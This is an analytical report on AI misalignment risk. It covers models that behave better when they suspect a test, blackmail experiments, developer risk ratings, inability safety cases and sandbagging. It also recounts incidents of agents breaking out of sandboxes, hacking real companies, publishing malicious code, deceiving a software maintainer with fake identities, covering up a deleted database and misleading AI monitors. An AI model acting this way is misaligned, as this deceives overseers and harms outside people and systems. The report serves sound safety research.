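Suppose each use of outside credentials is the start of an attempt to do something harmful. Under the loss formula, a thirteenfold fall in attempts would outweigh any increase in skill if Mythos 5 would have completed at least about 8% of its attempts, because no successor can complete more than 100%. Larger losses or weaker safeguards could still reverse the result.

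### Models that suspect a test

The low rates for newer models are hard to interpret because these models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Combining this figure with the sandbox result illustrates the difficulty, although they come from different tests. A model might suspect a test in 96% of runs and misbehave in 3.1% of all runs. If its suspicion made no difference, it would also misbehave in 3.1% of the runs where it suspected nothing. But if all the misbehaviour occurred in that 4% of runs, its rate there would be about 78%. The overall rate is consistent with both cases.

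A model can also suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses how Anthropic examined its models' internal workings to measure how often awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. This happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The model might have changed something trivial, or it might have decided not to misbehave.

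Experiments on older models suggest that models often behave better when they think they are being tested. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. That comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because a model that had decided on blackmail might have been less likely to mention a test. Changing the model's internal state gives better evidence. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour also increased when researchers removed evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it.

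A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better, though. In 12 of its 20 runs of the training-job scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated that the scenario might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the job in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight. A model might also misbehave more in a test because it thinks nobody real will suffer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. In the paper's simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

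According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Improved training would mean the attempt rate has fallen, but if the models recognized the test, the rate in real use may not have changed.

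### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

Anthropic used a comparison with a mountaineering guide to explain how Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could be both its best-aligned model and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. In an example with invented numbers, a careless novice guide makes a serious mistake on 2% of climbs but leads people up gentle hills, where one such mistake in 100 is fatal. A careful expert makes one on 0.5% of climbs but works on cliffs, where one in ten is fatal. The novice's clients face a fatal accident on one climb in 5,000 and the expert's on one in 2,000, so harder climbs can outweigh greater care.

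Anthropic's risk update described three changes that increased the risks of Mythos Preview's work. The model was significantly more capable than its predecessors, people used it more autonomously, and its skill in software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. The Claude Mythos Preview system card gives an example of the effect of wider access. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation, and despite specific warnings to be careful, it took down all the similar evaluations that other people were running. A model without access to the shared system could have made the same mistake without affecting anyone else.

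The claim about alignment is based on tests. The claim about risk is a judgement about harm that hadn't happened, and a reasonable one, since all three changes would increase either the completion rate or the size of the loss. The test results for Mythos Preview were not all good, though. The UK AI Security Institute found that none of the models it tested sabotaged research unprompted. But when it placed them partway through a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7.

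Results for later models are also mixed. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 by most measures of alignment and was about as aligned as Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 but less aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models, which were more capable. Up to that point, capability and good behaviour had mostly improved together, but Anthropic then rated Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment, noting that it was still sometimes reckless or destructive.

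Mythos 5's general rating gave little indication of its 39% rate in the weakened sandbox. An average across many behaviours can look good while one dangerous tendency remains common, and a more capable agent may have more opportunities to act on that tendency. The mountain-guide comparison therefore explains how risk can rise, but its premise that each new guide is more careful doesn't always hold.

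### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's assessments of misalignment risk rose gradually. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be very low, but not fully negligible. The rating was still "very low" in February 2026. In April it became "very low, but higher than for previous models". It rose to "low" in the risk report of 14 August, which covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The risk report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

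Anthropic attributed the change mainly to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, and thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. The company distinguishes misalignment it has observed from misalignment it may have missed, which could appear everywhere or only in particular contexts. For each kind, it considers how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it could do and how likely safeguards are to prevent that harm.

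Much of this argument depends on the claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it relies on, for example by planning harm without leaving evidence. Without this ability, a model with a severe hidden goal would probably have shown warning signs. Anthropic had also made this argument about its earlier models. The company is also less confident that its safeguards would stop a hidden goal that affected the model's behaviour everywhere, so it relies more on such a goal being unlikely.

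Some invented numbers show why this one claim matters so much. Suppose a model without covert capabilities has a 0.5% chance of having a severe hidden goal, and an attempt would have a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards. For a model with covert capabilities, the chances are 5% and 60%.

| | Lacks covert capabilities | Has covert capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe hidden goal | 0.5% | 5% |
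| Chance of getting past safeguards | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of both** | **0.025%** | **3%** |

A developer who is 95% sure that the model lacks these capabilities should estimate the combined chance at about 0.17%, with most of that coming from the 5% chance of being wrong. If confidence falls to 90%, the estimate rises to about 0.32%. The estimate almost doubles without anyone discovering a hidden goal, so a developer can have good reason to raise a risk rating without finding that its model has become worse.

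Relying on comparisons between models can also carry an old judgement forward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, partly justified its assessment by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, the company published the higher rating. If an earlier model's assessment proves too optimistic, assessments that depend on it also need revising.

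### METR's reasons for agreeing

METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

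The two organizations' agreement is therefore less reassuring than their shared rating suggests. Anthropic also relied on limited ability, citing a lack of covert capabilities, but it gave alignment evidence and safeguards as further reasons for confidence. If METR is right that those reasons are weaker, a more capable model trained and monitored in the same way could pose a much greater risk. In November, Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low.

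### Google DeepMind's inability case

An inability argument is a case that a system is safe because it lacks the skills to cause the harm in question. Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, concerning severe harm from a model that secretly pursues a wrong goal. The case has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
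2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both claims are true, the developer doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are good. The case also holds as long as either ability is missing, so the developer doesn't have to show that the model lacks both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and making its tests public, but doubted both parts of the safety case.

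The reviewers found little support for the first part. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. The reviewers answered with two accidents in which a single mistaken change got past ordinary controls and did enormous damage without any stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

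These accidents show that severe harm doesn't require stealth, which is a serious problem for a case that treats stealth as necessary. They are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage, because an agent that wanted to do harm repeatedly might still need to hide. Human employees are also an imperfect comparison because AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can review, and many copies of a model may make the same error.

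The second part depends on tests of stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if Gemini lacked each ability than if it had it. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use, where it might have other tools or remember earlier work. Google DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

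The reviewers held the case to the standard they would expect for deploying the model, and tried to show that it was unsafe. It was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or intended it only as research. Their criticism is therefore a stronger argument against basing deployment decisions on such a case than against its value as research. They attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to Google DeepMind.

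### When inability runs out

Safety arguments based on a model's inability are valid only for a limited time because developers are trying to improve their models. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness, and some of the abilities behind stealth, also make an AI product more useful. A developer whose safety argument depends on a model lacking these abilities is therefore weakening that argument as it works to make the product more useful. The reviewers recommend that every inability case state how long it will remain valid and what observations would invalidate it.

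Risk can rise abruptly between model generations because harmful plans often need several things to go right. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success. If each step works 50% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds in 11% of attempts, and at 95% in 60%. A developer who saw only that a model had become somewhat more reliable at each step could badly underestimate the increase in risk.

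Regular testing helps only if it keeps pace with model progress. Google DeepMind uses early-warning thresholds, and if a model stays below one, the company assumes that models developed before the next round of tests won't reach the dangerous level. This assumption is reasonable when progress between tests is small compared with the safety margin. After a jump as large as the one to Mythos Preview, a margin based on past progress might be too small.

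A developer can also argue that a model is unable to cause harm because its access is limited, but this argument weakens in a similar way. By April 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely on it alone, because Mythos Preview's work inside the company gave the model the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions under consideration. The model still lacked permission to manage access controls. Developers can keep such restrictions however capable a model becomes, although a more skilled model may be better at getting around them.

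Once a model could cause serious harm, a developer needs evidence that it won't try or that safeguards would stop it. Behaviour tests can help show that it won't try, but only if good results don't depend on the model recognizing a test. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to models' internal workings. With this access, testers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether it still behaves well, as in the experiment on Sonnet 4.5. This is more informative than adding tests that the model recognizes, but it depends on finding and suppressing every form of that awareness.

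Safeguards usually include a second AI model that monitors the first, but UK AISI reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The labelling experiment shows that a monitor may also approve of what the other model did and give it a false label. Developers can reduce this risk by using monitors from different model families and having people check a sample of the monitors' decisions, but people can review only a small part of what many agents produce.

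Barrett and colleagues also want evidence about how a developer works, as regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests why this evidence matters. During development, the company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of capability, but that the same standard of work would be insufficient for much more capable models.

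### Risk from mostly aligned models

If developers reduce attempts to a very low rate, the remaining risk might come from rare failures or from goals that the models have consistently hidden. The researcher Rohan Subramani asked colleagues about this in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (November 2026). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.

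Subramani is about 90% confident that current AI systems try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If so, Subramani thinks it about 80% likely that systems will continue to do this up to early superintelligence. Together, these imply a 72% chance of reaching that point with mostly aligned systems. Subramani also thinks the existential risk from misalignment would exceed 10% even if they do, because of how the systems might act on the few remaining inputs, but sees a 20% chance of changing this view within six months.

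Suppose an agent pursues a dangerous wrong goal once in a million tasks. A developer who ran 10,000 tests would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, but a billion tasks in real use would include about 1,000 attempts. Those attempts might do little harm if the agent were incompetent, but if it completed most of them, even one attempt per million tasks could be too many.

Owen Cotton-Barratt disagrees with the claim about the remaining risk. Cotton-Barratt thinks most of the danger comes from AI systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, but that rare failures make it significantly more likely that the world ends up with such systems. For example, a model that usually behaves well might sabotage the training of its successor. In Cotton-Barratt's view, Subramani would be right to emphasize rare failures if they more than double the total risk, because more than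 half of it would then disappear without them. Cotton-Barratt tentatively guesses that they don't increase it that much.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo questioned the first claim by asking whether it would also be true of human slaves. People forced to work may obey on almost every task while wanting something very different, so their obedience reveals little about what they would do given a realistic chance of escape. If the comparison applies to AI, an agent could look mostly aligned because it had rarely been able to act on its real goal, and greater competence would give it more opportunities to do so.

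## Incidents in which agents acted on real systems

Agents have also done harm, or come close to it, on real people's systems. In each case, it matters what the agent was asked to do, what it did, whether the cause was a wrong goal, a false belief or carelessness, and whether a less able agent would have failed. The last is usually the hardest to establish, because few investigators have replayed an incident with a different model.

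### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an AI coding agent from Replit. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days with the agent on a front end for a database of business contacts, and had then told it to freeze the code. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted the live database during the freeze. Lemkin alleged that it then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible, according to SFist (2025). Replit did recover the data, and The Stack pointed out that the company's documentation already explained how to undo such changes.

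The agent said it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Deleting the data didn't help with the app, so carelessness is the most likely cause. The agent's claim about recovery may have come from ignorance. The fabricated reports, if Lemkin is right about them, look more like an attempt to seem successful.

Deleting a database takes little skill, so a less able agent could have done the same damage. A more capable agent might have obeyed the freeze, or at least known how to undo the deletion. The case therefore counts against the premise that incompetence keeps agents harmless. The alleged cover-up fits the masking argument better, because a more skilful cover-up might have fooled Lemkin.

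### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had broken out of its sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. As McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress asked Anthropic whether it could affirm that there were no others.

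In September, Anthropic (2026) reported one more incident, from January, in a longer assessment. Staff had found it in August, while preparing material for METR, in a set of transcripts that the company's automated search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

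All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. One outside company built all the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits, and, as is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products.

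| Model | Assigned exercise | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Break into a machine, which it made unreachable by mistake | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat app | Downloaded a real company's user records and, in the run studied most closely, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
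| Internal research model | Break into a machine that shut down partway through | Broke into an unrelated system and downloaded files | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Break into a fictional company | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside machines, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |

The damage from the Mythos 5 incident was limited. Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security firms that install new software in isolation to inspect it. PyPI, the public library of Python software where the model had published its package, removed the package within an hour.

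### Why Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on those statements. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even if doing so could cause harm.

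The case against Mythos 5 is the most serious. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies were asked directly, whereas the original model had to raise the matter itself. It had also been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, which gave it a fair reason to doubt signs of access.

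The replays are better evidence. Researchers restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the malicious package and added signs that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of the replays, the same rate as without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing there, and in 22% of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated alternative.

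If a false belief had been the whole cause, weakening it should have changed what the model did. Mythos 5 seems to have given too little weight to whether its belief was true. Reminders about limits also lost their effect quickly. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since.

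Opus 4.7's behavior was closer to an honest mistake. It recognized that the company was real, and said so 89% of the time when asked, but it assumed that the exercise covered the company because the names were nearly identical and it could reach the site. It was careless not to check this assumption. When researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Further signs that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut the share to zero.

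The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica. When it later recognized a real company, it stopped. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's remark in July that this behaviour, the kind it most wanted, occurred only in the most recent of the three cases. When researchers later replayed the moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck rather than a sign of progress.

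The early version of Opus 4.6 also tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command didn't work. When researchers offered the internal model a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. Neither result suggests that attacking outsiders was a goal in itself for these models.

Anthropic found that the models in the four incidents didn't try to hide evidence of their actions or evade oversight, and it saw no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. The model may have been adjusting its answers to its audience, but the difference is modest and is not evidence that it hid its actions.

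An agent can also escape notice without hiding anything. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor, also an AI model, to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Without those statements, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

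### Whether weaker models would have failed

Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, most of them attempts to get an account that would let it publish its package. A less able or less persistent agent would probably have got stuck at registration and harmed no one.

Anthropic also put other models in Mythos 5's place at the point where it committed to its plan. Several, mostly older models, continued with the plan in a third to a half of replays, compared with about 77% for Mythos 5. The newer Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never continued. These replays measure willingness with some of the necessary skill supplied, because they start a model from a position it might never have reached by itself. As the masking argument predicts, some older models were willing to do this and may have stayed harmless because they would have got stuck earlier. Anthropic cautions that a single step taken from another model's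 transcript is an unreliable guide to what a model would do from the start.

Lack of skill also helped cause two of the incidents. Opus 4.7 attacked its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag before it looked elsewhere. The early Opus 4.6 broke its own exercise by accident. A more skilled model might have finished the task inside the simulation and never reached a real company's systems. As in Taylor's argument about uneven skill, these models were competent enough to break into someone's system but not to do or judge the rest of the task well.

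Anthropic then built two simulations to compare the models more systematically. In one, a model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside its stated limits. In the other, a model doing ordinary programming work couldn't finish without probing or breaching the limits of its sandbox.

| Model | Did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in programming work |
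|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Models' readiness to overstep a boundary did not always grow with capability. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did, and Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, never tried. These figures depend on an automated tester that actively looked for bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, the newest models did severe harm only when they said, correctly, that the environment was fake.

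Training explains part of Mythos 5's poor result. Anthropic trained two versions, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded for accepting failure. The company worried that this practice made the model lazy, and employees found the version without it much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one. It now considers removing the practice tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A product decision can therefore strongly affect an agent's willingness to overstep, even when its skill barely changes.

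### Deception in a British test

The most deceptive case came from a capture-the-flag exercise described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute ran the exercise 122 times in July with seven models. Unlike Anthropic, it gave the agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that the test didn't permit against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

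In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the agents had nearly succeeded.

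The institute concluded that the agent used deception to complete the exercise, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone or told it not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, which would encourage an agent to go outside them. But agents also went outside the limits in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole cause. The institute couldn't determine when the agent understood that its targets were real.

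A weaker agent might not have been able to run several false identities or keep up the effort for so long. This one was skilled enough to attempt the deception but not to succeed, and its failure was visible and apparently harmless. The agent is therefore close to the clumsy one in the masking argument. A more persuasive agent with the same aim might have got the code approved.

The numbers from this test are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. But the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages inviting others to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. It is also unclear whether the other five models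 lacked the skill to do these things or the inclination.

Outside experts disagreed about what the episode meant. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replied in effect that the same behaviour keeps appearing at several companies, which still can't prevent it even though they all stand to lose billions from it.

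Mitchell's point explains the hacking better than the deception, because the agents were asked to break into a simulated network, not to mislead a volunteer who maintains public software. In Anthropic's sandbox simulation, the models also overstepped in ordinary programming work, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to hacking. But Mitchell is right that different human choices, such as tighter control of internet access, would probably have prevented all of these incidents.

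### A simulated version of the Hugging Face attack

Anthropic rebuilt a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack to separate willingness from skill. The exercise had no honest solution, and the researchers made the attack easy so that a lack of hacking ability wouldn't explain a model's failure to carry it out. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. For this attack at least, the ordinary models' good results were not due to incompetence. The experiment can't establish why OpenAI's agent attacked the real company, but it suggests that training that rewards cheating could make such attacks more likely.

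### METR's collection of 44 incidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For this work, METR collected cases in which agents clearly and knowingly acted against a user's intentions, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 so far. In 25 of these, the agent both exceeded the scope of its task and engaged in some form of deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

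Some of the deception took skill. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, secureainow describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened its stated margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspiciously precise. Another agent faked a screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had finished the job.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. In the incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute, the agents likewise zealously pursued tasks they had been given and showed no sign of a separate plan.

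### Whether the masking argument covers zeal

"Get the flag by any route" is a wrong goal, because the developers want the model to get the flag inside the exercise. The masking argument applies to this goal too, because an agent that will use any available route becomes more dangerous as it learns to use more routes.

The argument fits some incidents better than others. Mythos 5 could recognize a real system when shown the evidence, and often went ahead after acknowledging that its target might be real, so more knowledge alone would probably not have stopped it. Opus 4.7 stopped when researchers made the limits clear, and better judgement might have prevented its attack altogether. The Replit agent probably needed to be more competent.

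If an agent is zealous rather than following a hidden plan, getting better at its assigned work removes some of the temptation to break the rules, because it wants only to finish the task and can more often do so honestly. This doesn't help when the task is impossible, as it was in several of these cases, or when cheating is easier.

Some risk assessments give this kind of harm too little weight. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic's main misalignment scenario concentrates on intentional harm, while the trouble at OpenAI was mostly incidental damage. That is a fair criticism of any assessment that looks mainly for hostile aims, because an outsider whose records an agent deletes is harmed just as much when the agent was only trying to win an exercise.

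### Why the counts are not rates

The rate of incidents per run depends almost entirely on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Its wider search found seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. Mythos 5 overstepped in about one in five of the British runs. None of these figures estimates how often an agent would overstep in ordinary use, because the totals include very different numbers of hard or impossible tasks with an open route to the internet.

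Uneven disclosure also distorts the counts. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how badly its models behave. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

Reports are especially likely to leave out failed attempts. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It reported only the most interesting ones and thinks there were probably other attempts that failed. This is a serious gap for the masking argument because, if failed attempts are left out, older and less capable agents will look better behaved than they were, and nobody can calculate what share of attempts succeeded.

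Comparisons of incident counts over time are also unreliable, because agents now do longer tasks with more access, which gives them more opportunities to cause incidents, and companies have started looking harder for them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, followed the July incidents, and the company has since added monitors that can halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Better searches will find more old incidents, and monitors that intervene in time will prevent new ones, so the count could rise or fall even if the models do not change.

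These capable agents' failures were discovered, though not always quickly. The British institute noticed unusual network traffic within about three days of the first unauthorized action and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. Anthropic took seven months to find the earliest of its four incidents. As thezvi points out, the company hadn't noticed any of the first three until OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look.

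METR says that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its collection if companies had applied it, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. That may be partly because agents are still bad at stealth, which METR found they were much weaker at than engineering. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the plan almost at once.
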